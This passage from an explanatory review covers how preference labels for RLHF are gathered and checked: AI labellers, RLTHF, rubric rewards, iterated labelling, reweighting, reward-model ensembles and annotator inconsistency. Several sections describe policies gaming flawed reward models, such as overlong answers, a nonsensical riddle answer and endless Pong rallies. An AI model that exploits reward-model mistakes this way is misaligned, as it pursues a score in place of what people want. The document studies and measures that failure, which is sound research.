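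Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. Instead, a language model rated each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probability. People preferred summaries from this version 60% of the time over those from the ordinary version with a labeller of the same size. One likely reason is that the ordinary reward model goes out of date as the policy changes. If a capable model can rate every new response, developers may not need people to label them either.

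According to Lambert, AI feedback began with pairwise preferences, then spread to evaluation and more recently to rewards based on written criteria.

### Asking people only about the hard cases

An AI labeller may be good enough on most pairs and bad on a few. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) try to find those few pairs and send only them to people. Their study, *RLTHF*, is mainly from Microsoft, and its name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback.

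GPT-4o first labels every pair, following the user's description of the task and criteria. The software trains a reward model on these labels and uses it to score both responses in each pair. It then subtracts the other response's score from the score of the one GPT-4o chose. A large positive gap means the label fits a pattern that the reward model learned from across the dataset. A gap near zero means no clear pattern applied to the pair, and a negative gap means the reward model ranks the two responses the opposite way from GPT-4o.

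The software sorts the pairs by gap and looks for two sharp bends in the resulting curve. It keeps the AI labels above the upper bend, which are probably right. It automatically reverses the labels at the very bottom, where the gap is at least as negative as the gap at the upper bend is positive. People start labelling just above those pairs, where the remaining AI labels are least reliable but the right answer is less obvious than at the very bottom.

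The next reward model trains on the human labels and on AI labels from the more reliable part of the curve. The software normally repeats each human label four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh it. The cycle then starts again, with early rounds leaving out a wide band of doubtful pairs and later rounds a narrower one.

Xu and colleagues ran this on a random quarter of HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's early comparisons, and a random quarter of TL;DR, the Reddit summaries. Each round used human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. On HH-RLHF, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with about 9,700 human labels, 6% of the full dataset. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with about 6,500, or 7%. The final reward models then relabelled the full datasets, and new reward models trained on the relabelled data reached 91.8%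 on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

The human labels were essential. In a version that started from a weaker labeller and used no human corrections, five rounds raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%. With corrections, accuracy reached 87.7%. Choosing which pairs people labelled also mattered, because the gain per human label on HH-RLHF was almost 16 times that from labelling random pairs.

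The claim that RLTHF matches full human annotation needs qualification because Xu and colleagues edited the human labels before running their experiments. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The edited labels served as the correct answers in every experiment, and the method also took its "human" corrections from them instead of from people. These accuracy figures therefore don't measure agreement with the annotators' original choices. Agreement that high would be very surprising, since annotators in projects like these agree with one another only about 63–77% of the time.

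The researchers reversed labels because both datasets contain many mistakes, which would otherwise have collected among the hard cases. Some of the reversed labels surely were mistakes, but others may have recorded preferences held by a minority of annotators, and the procedure had no way to separate the two. Reversing labels also made the target easier to match, because a reward model could predict every remaining label. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that, with 6–7% of the labels, RLTHF could largely recover the pattern that a reward model had extracted from all of them.

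Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO and compared them with the supervised model on about 4,000 test prompts per dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than human raters, judged the comparisons.

| Labels used for DPO | Wins on HH-RLHF | Wins on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, edited | 55.7% | 60.2% |
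| All human labels, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF beat the edited human labels by 2.4 and 2.1 points, only about twice the sampling error expected with 4,000 prompts. The main evidence that the editing helped is the much larger gap between edited and original labels on HH-RLHF, which also depends on Claude's judgement. A trial in which new annotators correct the pairs and other people judge the policies would test the 6–7% figure much more rigorously.

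### Rubrics and curation at scale

Since 2025, developers have also used AI feedback with more specific instructions. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response, often written for one particular prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted total:

r(x, y) = w₁c₁(x, y) + w₂c₂(x, y) + … + wₖcₖ(x, y)

Each c records whether the response meets a criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a single criterion with a weight of one, such as "matches the known answer", gives the automatic reward already common in mathematics and programming. Rubrics extend this reward to questions without one correct answer.

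For the earlier question about whether two medicines are safe together, a pharmacist could give a weight of 0.5 to naming the interaction, 0.3 to avoiding invented doses and 0.2 to saying when to seek help. An answer that missed the interaction could then score at most 0.5, however confident or well written it was. The pharmacist writes one rubric, and the program can apply it to thousands of responses.

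*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can also penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument that happens to reach the right answer. People don't always write the rubrics, however. QuRL, one of the systems in the survey, extracts the criteria for each question from web pages, so its rubrics depend on the accuracy of those pages. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that explicit criteria make supervision easier to interpret. A developer can see which criterion a response failed, but can't learn this from a single preference label.

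People and language models can also curate ordinary preference labels together. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset of 40 million preference pairs. People verified some of the annotations, and language models used that guidance to curate the rest. At the estimated $5.60 per comparison for Llama 2, 40 million human labels would have cost about $224 million. The developers trained eight reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 26 million of the pairs and reported the best results at the time on seven reward-model benchmarks. This is good evidence that light human guidance can produce competitive reward models, but weaker evidence about how much people would like a policy trained with them.

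### Shared errors and spot checks

A language model doesn't get tired and can apply the same instructions to millions of pairs. The main objection to AI labels is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

If five annotators each mislabel 20% of pairs, independently, their unanimous labels will be wrong only about once in a thousand times. Now suppose a model also mislabels 20% of pairs, but it gets the same 15% wrong every time and mislabels a random 6% of the rest each time. If it labels every pair five times, its labels will be unanimous on 77% of pairs, and about 19% of those unanimous labels will be wrong. Collecting more labels from the same model would not correct the 15% it always gets wrong.

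Experiments that averaged repeated AI judgements haven't shown the large gains one would hope for if the errors were independent. Bai and colleagues averaged five samples of reasoning and got a small improvement on 438 test comparisons. When Lee and colleagues averaged several samples, agreement with human annotators fell. They had more success with a bias they already knew about. Their AI labellers, especially the smaller ones, tended to favour a response because of its position, so they asked about each pair once in each order and averaged the results. That correction depended on knowing about the bias, so errors that nobody has thought to look for remain a problem.

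Human annotators share errors too, as in the medicine example, but a developer can at least hire people with different backgrounds. A single labelling model's biases affect every label it produces. Adding a second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

Defenders of AI labelling reply that people can spot-check it, as Rafailov and colleagues did with their GPT-4 judge. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over PPO's only 47% of the time, while people chose them 58% of the time. The researchers saw that GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. A few hundred human judgements were enough to expose this fault, and asking GPT-4 to consider conciseness as well removed much of it, raising its figure to 54%.

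A spot check of AI labels can also be inexpensive. Having people label 400 random pairs would estimate how often the AI labels agree with theirs to within about four percentage points, and would cost roughly $2,200 at the Llama 2 estimate. The same human labels can help correct the AI ones. Liu and colleagues describe recent statistical work on combining many biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones, with guarantees for recovering people's preferences.

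Which pairs people check matters as much as how many. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake consistently, RLTHF's reward model can learn it as a pattern. The mislabelled pairs then get large positive gaps and look easy, while people check pairs at the other end of the curve. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the apparently easy pairs before the first round, but fewer than 0.1% of the data, which is at most about 160 pairs for HH-RLHF. That would reveal widespread labelling errors, but a mistake affecting 2% of the pairs would turn up only about three times and would be hard to notice among the ordinary disagreements between annotators.

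A better check would sample each important topic separately, include pairs on which the AI labeller and the reward model confidently agree, and use people who can recognise the mistake. Lee and colleagues themselves say that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. Checking 400 pairs in each of 20 topics would require 8,000 labels, about as many as RLTHF used on each dataset. At the estimated price per Llama 2 label, that would cost around $45,000, or more with experts, compared with about $8 million for the full Llama 2 set.

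## The case for collecting new human labels during training

The main argument for collecting new labels during training is that a reward model's scores are least reliable on the responses the policy is learning to give. After enough reinforcement learning updates, the policy gives responses unlike any that people compared. A careful spot check of the old labels can show whether they are right about the compared responses, but not whether the reward model scores the new ones correctly.

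### Why correct labels become less useful

Suppose a starting policy answers a certain kind of question in 50 to 150 words. Within that range, annotators nearly always prefer the longer answer because it leaves less out, so the reward model learns that longer is better. Training raises the typical answer to 200 words, then 400. The score keeps rising, although people would start to prefer the shorter answer at around 250 words. Every label is correct, and another 10,000 labels on answers of 50 to 150 words would only strengthen the bias towards length, whereas a few hundred comparisons between 200-word and 400-word answers would probably correct it. Gao and colleagues also use length as an example, and mention that in other experiments their policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

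This is distribution shift, in which a model learns from one population of examples and then has to score another. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more labels on the starting policy's responses don't solve it. Even with unlimited labels, the reward model that best fits people's preferences on those responses would differ from the one that best fits them on the current policy's responses. The two would agree if a reward model could represent people's preferences perfectly, but real reward models are too simple for that, and they are most accurate on the kinds of response that are common in their training data. Labelling more of the starting policy's responses therefore improves the fit to those responses, but after the first update, training needs a reward model that fits the current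 policy's responses.

The policy also doesn't change at random. Training moves it towards whatever scores highly, which includes responses that the reward model overrates by mistake. Gao and colleagues give an example that uses best-of-N sampling and a very small reward model. The prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The highest-scoring of ten responses was "A sponge", with a score of 0.23. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris, with a score of 0.90. The more responses there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them benefits from a mistake in the reward model. (Single prompts are erratic, though. The winner among 30,000 responses was about potholes, and by the researchers' own standard it was slightly better than the sponge.)

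### How overoptimisation develops

Finding out when training starts to do harm requires judging the policy's responses at many points in a run. This would take many human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and recorded the gold score during training as a substitute for human judgments.

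The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Simple formulas fit the gold score well as a function of d, the distance from the starting policy, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The constants a and b depend on the reward model, and the starting policy's gold score is zero. The peak is where the slope of each formula is zero.

| | Best-of-N sampling | Reinforcement learning |
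|---|---|---|
| Gold score at distance d | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/4b | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain has gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.5 for reinforcement learning. The gold score peaks at a distance of about 2.7, or a KL divergence of 7.4, where it is 1.36 above its starting value. At a KL divergence of about 55, the gain is gone, and further training makes the policy worse than the initial model. If b were 0.4, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 20, with a gain of 1.79. In the experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of b, so training could go further before the gold score began to fall.

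The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using runs with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep improvement.

Gao and colleagues think that b mostly reflects responses outside the reward model's training data, the part of the problem that on-policy data should reduce. The constant a partly reflects noise in the reward model's scores, which would lower performance somewhat even if the policy's responses stayed similar to that training data.

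A developer could instead stop training early or raise the KL penalty. In these experiments the two had much the same effect. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, although the researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to their settings. To stop at the gold score's peak, the developer also has to know where it is. The reward model's score is still rising at that point, so the developer needs some other judgement of the current responses. If people provide it, they are already doing part of a new labelling round.

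Training directly on the labels, as DPO does, doesn't avoid overoptimisation either. Rafailov and colleagues had left open how it would appear in DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length changed the results at a given KL divergence but did not remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

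More labels help in any case. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different labels improved the gold score substantially, while going over the same labels four times did not improve it.

But the benefit of extra labels shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), which used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, found that performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed from the starting policy. Once K exceeds log M, letting the policy move further doesn't improve performance without more labels. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √(log M) by only 12%. The formula doesn't account for which policy wrote the responses, so it doesn't show whether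 those 90,000 extra labels would help more on newer responses.

All these curves depend on a model used in place of people. Gao and colleagues point out that their setting leaves out a second kind of overoptimisation, which happens when the labels themselves differ from what people want.

### Labelling once and labelling throughout

Researchers usually call labelling "offline" if it all happens before reinforcement learning and "online" if it continues during training, but they don't use the terms consistently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes its method as entirely offline, although the researchers repeatedly sent annotators large batches of comparisons and retrained their models on all the labels collected so far. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) counts Anthropic's weekly updates, which followed a similar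 cycle, as online. A more useful distinction is whether any of the labelled responses came from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared the two approaches on Atari games and simulated robots. Normally, people watched pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the one in which better things happened, while the policy and the reward model were both being trained. For the robots, a quarter of the labels were collected at the start, on clips from an untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell gradually, to half its initial level after 2 million frames, so the reward model was reasonable early on but kept learning about new behaviour.

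"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports an experiment that collected all the labels at the beginning of training, with poor results. The reward model captured only part of the real goal, and a policy that maximised that part could behave very strangely. In Pong, for example, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The paper concludes that human feedback generally needs to continue during reinforcement learning.

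A program supplied the labels in this test by choosing the clip with the higher true score, so human error cannot explain the failure. The policies began by moving at random, and clips of random play show little of what a competent player does. A fine-tuned language model can already write reasonable answers before reinforcement learning begins, so the difference between labelling once and labelling throughout would probably be smaller for a language model.

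Ziegler and colleagues compared the two approaches using language models and human annotators. In 71% of comparisons, annotators preferred summaries of Reddit posts from the policy trained with labels collected throughout training. The other policy, whose reward model had learned only from the original language model's responses, often wrote inaccurate summaries.

The two approaches performed almost equally on the simpler tasks of continuing a passage in a positive or vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 labels each, they tied on positive style, and labelling throughout training won 52% of the comparisons on descriptive style. Labelling four times as many of the original model's responses also made little difference, with win rates of 52% and 53% over the smaller set. These tasks seem to have needed few labels. The researchers gave no error bars because they did not know how much results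 would vary between training runs, so a 52–48 result is no evidence of a real difference.

The 71% result is stronger, although the annotators' apparent preference for copied sentences may have inflated it. The other policy produced inaccurate summaries, so that preference probably doesn't fully explain the result.

Labelling throughout training also depends on annotators working at the right times. In the Atari experiments, training on real annotators' labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer labels from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may be partly because contractors worked at uneven rates, which concentrated their labels on a few stages of the policy's development. Their annotators needed only three to five seconds per comparison. Reading two long answers takes much longer, which is one reason to pause training and collect labels in separate rounds.

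### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula gives a prediction for such rounds, known as iterated RLHF. Suppose that k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, with a new reward model every time. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold score is

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

Using k rounds therefore adds b·d·log k to the gain. In the earlier example, with b = 0.5 and a distance of 2.7, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to about 3.2. This is probably too optimistic, because short rounds get their advantage from the steep part of the curve near zero, where the formula is least reliable. The researchers expected the prediction to fail below some minimum distance per round, but they did not test it.

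Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels and a 410-million-parameter policy against that reward model. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

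The gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. After the first round, optimising past a KL divergence of about 200 made the gold score collapse to below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed above zero even at high KL divergences, provided each round had restarted from the fine-tuned model. The improvements became smaller after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every version the researchers used.

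They tried three ways of using the old labels:

| Labels used to train the reward model in round four | Number of comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All labels from all four rounds | 4,000 | Best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| A sample from all four rounds | 1,000 | Clearly better than round one |
| Only the labels from round four | 1,000 | Clearly better than round one, slightly behind the sample |

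The pooled labels cover more policies, but there are also four times as many of them. Wolf and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a reward model trained on 4,000 pairs from the starting policy, which would show how much of the improvement came from quantity alone. The last row is better evidence for new labels because it uses the same number of comparisons as round one, so the improvement has to come from which responses the gold model compared.

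Christiano and colleagues used only the latest 3,000 labels for their Atari reward models, so that new labels would have enough influence. For a language model, throwing away old comparisons seems wasteful if they are still correct, because they help the reward model recognise ordinary bad answers that the current policy no longer gives.

Going back to the original fine-tuned model at the start of each round was also the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Starting from an average of the latest policy's weights and those of its own starting point gave steady improvement but could not fix the worst runs. These results count against Gao and colleagues' prediction, which assumes that each round continues from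 where the last one stopped. New labels can correct the reward model, but a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one may be hard to repair.

A larger reward model, not human annotators, supplied the labels in this experiment, and it applied the same standard in every round. The experiment shows that repeated labelling helps a small reward model imitate the larger one. Human annotators disagree with one another, and some leave between rounds. The models were also very small by current standards.

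Repeating the experiment with human labelers would not be especially expensive. At the estimated $5.60 per Llama 2 comparison, four rounds of 1,000 labels would cost about $22,000. Eight independent runs would cost about $180,000 for the labels, plus the cost of having people judge the policies. Adding a group of policies trained on 4,000 labels, all collected on the starting policy's outputs, would show how much the timing of the labels matters.

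### Reweighting the old labels

Some researchers accept the argument about distribution shift but try to deal with it without new labels. Ackermann and colleagues use importance weighting, which gives each old comparison more influence if the current policy would be likely to produce it. For a pair of responses A and B to a prompt x, the weight is

w = [π(A|x) · π(B|x)] / [π₀(A|x) · π₀(B|x)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the responses. If the current policy gives A four times as often as before and B half as often, the pair gets a weight of 2. The developer multiplies each comparison's loss by its weight and retrains the reward model. With enough data, this gives the best reward model for the current policy, even though every label is old.

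Retraining after every update would take too much computation, so the researchers retrained once per 100,000 training samples. At the same time, they changed the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original model. They tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model scored above the dataset's reference response.

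| Task and policy | DPO | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With reweighting, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat answers, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat answers, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

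The method beat both alternatives every time, with much larger gains on summaries than on chat. The win rate still rose from 57.0% to 70.4% when the researchers replaced the gold model with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, as both labeller and judge. However, only the first row averages several runs.

The evidence that the weights caused the improvement is weaker. In a separate summarization experiment with one run per method, ordinary reinforcement learning won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without any reweighting. The remaining four points are not much larger than the 2.7-point standard deviation between runs of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same task.

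The importance weights were also very weak. Weights for whole responses can vary enormously, which makes the reward model unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that was a million times as likely under the new policy would then count at most 1.4% more than before. This may still help, since some pairs become vastly less likely as the policy changes, but it is much weaker than the full correction in the theory.

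More fundamentally, reweighting can't add information about responses that nobody labelled. In the length example, if no answer in the dataset exceeds 150 words, no choice of weights would teach the reward model that a 400-word answer is too long. Ackermann and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible text at least some probability, so the formula always works in theory. But a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of those texts. The method also requires the exact probability the original policy gave each response, which developers often won't have if they use somebody else's dataset.

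### Using several reward models

Another approach tries to detect when the reward model's scores are unreliable. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. The five tend to give similar scores to responses like those they were trained on. On unfamiliar responses their mistakes may differ, so a large spread in their scores is a sign that the scores may be wrong.

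Suppose five reward models score one response at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 5.0, and all five score another at 2.3. Averaging the scores favours the first response, 2.6 to 2.3, so the policy can still exploit the one model that overrates it. Taking the lowest score favours the second, 2.3 to 1.9. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, it also favours the second, 2.3 to 1.88.

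Coste and colleagues tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some experiments they reversed a quarter of its labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to overoptimisation, but the average did when labels were noisy. All three gave a better final gold score than a single reward model, by around 30% without noise and as much as 75% with it.

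In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a penalty 20 times as strong, and the policy then improved much less. Four or five reward models were enough to get most of the benefit.

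These are good results for a method that needs no extra labels, but all five models learn from the same comparisons. In the length example, each would learn that longer is better, and all five could give similarly high scores to a 400-word answer that people would dislike. Random label errors are easier to handle than a consistent mistake because each model will fit the random errors slightly differently.

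Coste and colleagues asked whether using several reward models would still help if developers also collected new labels. Wolf and colleagues later tried combining the reward models from successive rounds of label collection, which had learned from different responses. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores was no better than using the newest model alone. By the fourth round, combinations of 160-million-parameter models came close to the results from pooling all the labels. Developers who can run several rounds might therefore combine reward models as well as collect new labels, but combining models does not replace the new labels needed to train them.

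Neither reweighting nor using multiple reward models has been tested directly against collecting the same number of new human labels. An AI labeller, like the one Lee and colleagues used, could also rate new responses cheaply if its judgements are good enough on the task. For tasks like the Reddit summaries, where the policy changes a lot and the early reward model is poor, the evidence favours spending part of the labelling budget after training has begun. This assumes that annotators can judge the new responses well, since a group that overrates confident wrong answers in the first round will probably do the same in later rounds.

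## The case for checking the labels first, and how labels drift

Whether a developer should buy more or fewer human labels depends partly on what the labels measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field has skipped the question of what labels measure. An annotator has to choose between two responses even if neither seems better, and might choose the other one the next day. An ordinary preference dataset would not show such inconsistency, because developers rarely ask the same person about the same pair twice.

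The developer's next step depends on what the labels reflect. If annotators have settled preferences and sometimes misclick, more labels per pair will correct the mistakes. If they have no preference about a pair, more labels will only confirm that the split is close to even. If their choices depend on how the instructions are worded, more labels under the same instructions will repeat the bias, including in new rounds that cover the policy's latest responses. A small repeat test adds about 5% to the cost of labelling, which is cheap compared with buying 100,000 labels of the wrong kind.

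### Four kinds of answer

The argument comes from survey research. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four kinds. Their examples come from PRISM, the public feedback dataset, and each shows one person's scores out of 100 for the same response.

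| Kind of answer | What it is | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers to finish the task | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
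| Measurement artefact | Misreading or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | Agreement with a user's statement about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

Constructed preferences still contain some information. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and the researchers agree that training on it can be reasonable. They object to training on variation caused by wording or presentation order. They also accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

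They propose telling the four kinds apart by asking the same question again later, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, and comparing answers to related questions. The score for the first test is the share of repeated questions that an annotator answers the same way. Choosing randomly between two options would score 50% on average.

These tests can't detect an annotator who consistently applies the wrong criterion. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each could repeat their own labels a month later. To find such differences, developers would have to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

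### What a repeat test can show

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use what they remember about a user, includes a repeat test of preference labels. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their original preference was slight, they did so in 17 of 29 comparisons, or 59%. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs with a strong preference.

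Agreement of 68% is consistent with two very different situations. In the first, annotators have a firm preference on every pair but mislabel 20% of the time. They would give the same label twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and a majority of five labels would nearly always recover the preference. In the second, annotators have stable preferences on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Agreement would be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 68%, but most pairs would have no preference to recover. A third label wouldn't distinguish the two situations, since all three labels would match 52% of the time in either case.

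Looking at which pairs change is more useful. The lower figure for slight preferences suggests that the instability is concentrated in some pairs, though with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance. Agreement between people also limits how many choices can be random. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so at most about 55% of their choices could have been random.

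How often annotators repeat a rating also depends on the scale. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again in reverse order. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, or 67%. But the average change was a third of a point, so these ratings were much steadier than choices between two options with 68% agreement.

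### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. Both contain scores instead of choices between two responses, so a change in score doesn't necessarily mean a change in preference. An annotator who scores everything 15 points lower on a bad day would still rank any two responses in the same order.

PRISM searched for similar prompts scored by the same person and counted a score gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. Its main result is that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. An appendix, using the same similarity threshold, counts 43,933 pairs and finds 55% of them inconsistent, so the overall rate is uncertain. In 70 of the 136 pairs, the prompts were identical but the responses were different, so the scores should differ if one response was better.

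Only 44 cases had the same prompt, response and model. The gap between the two scores averaged 35 points. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These cases are good evidence that some people score the same text very differently at different times. They don't show how common this is, because the researchers chose them for their inconsistency. The classification also depends on what the researchers thought people could plausibly have preferences about. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. But they didn't match the cases on the earlier conversation, and a polite reply to a thank-you might deserve a lower score after bad advice.

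For the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

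The average rating for the second reactor prompt was about 15 points lower than for the first. The annotators as a group may have reacted to the wording or seen a real difference between the requests. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. For two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

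In the result most relevant to training, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This would be a large change to the labels for harmful content, but whether it improves them depends on how the filter measures inconsistency.

The filter doesn't use repeated items. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated this ratio for each annotator and theme:

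inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that annotator's ratings

They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

Suppose five privacy requests range from harmless to dangerous. One annotator rates all five at 80. Another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and would give the same ratings next week. If random sets of the second annotator's ratings vary by a similar amount, that person's ratio is about 1. The first annotator's ratio is zero, provided their ratings vary on other topics. The filter would keep the first annotator and might remove the second, who could just be distinguishing more carefully between requests. In PluriHarms, the ratio varied more between themes than between annotators, as you would expect if it partly reflects how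 much the prompts within a theme differ.

The filter may therefore remove people with real but unusual views. The half of annotators with higher ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness. But the more permissive annotators may have a settled standard and see real differences within a theme, while the stricter ones rate nearly everything in it as harmful. In that case, removing the permissive half would impose the stricter standard instead of removing noise. The filter probably wouldn't exclude a particular demographic group, since demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio.

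The size of the effect is also less certain than the paper's main figures suggest. Dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average rating by about 6.6 points. The paper says filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves.

The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all annotators, the verdict flipped on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The headline figure of 18.6% matches the 17 flips alone if there were about 91 prompts, or all 28 flips if there were about 150. In the second case, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped only about 11% of verdicts. The simulation also didn't include a randomly chosen half for comparison, so we can't tell how many close verdicts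 flip merely because the pool is smaller. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

A filter based on repeated items would be fairer, because an annotator with an unusual view can pass by giving the same answer again. It would still make mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. Even with 20, an annotator who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run would score below 70% about one time in eleven.

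### Where label drift comes from

Inconsistency becomes label drift when the changes go mostly in one direction. If annotators switch from A to B as often as from B to A, the overall split stays the same.

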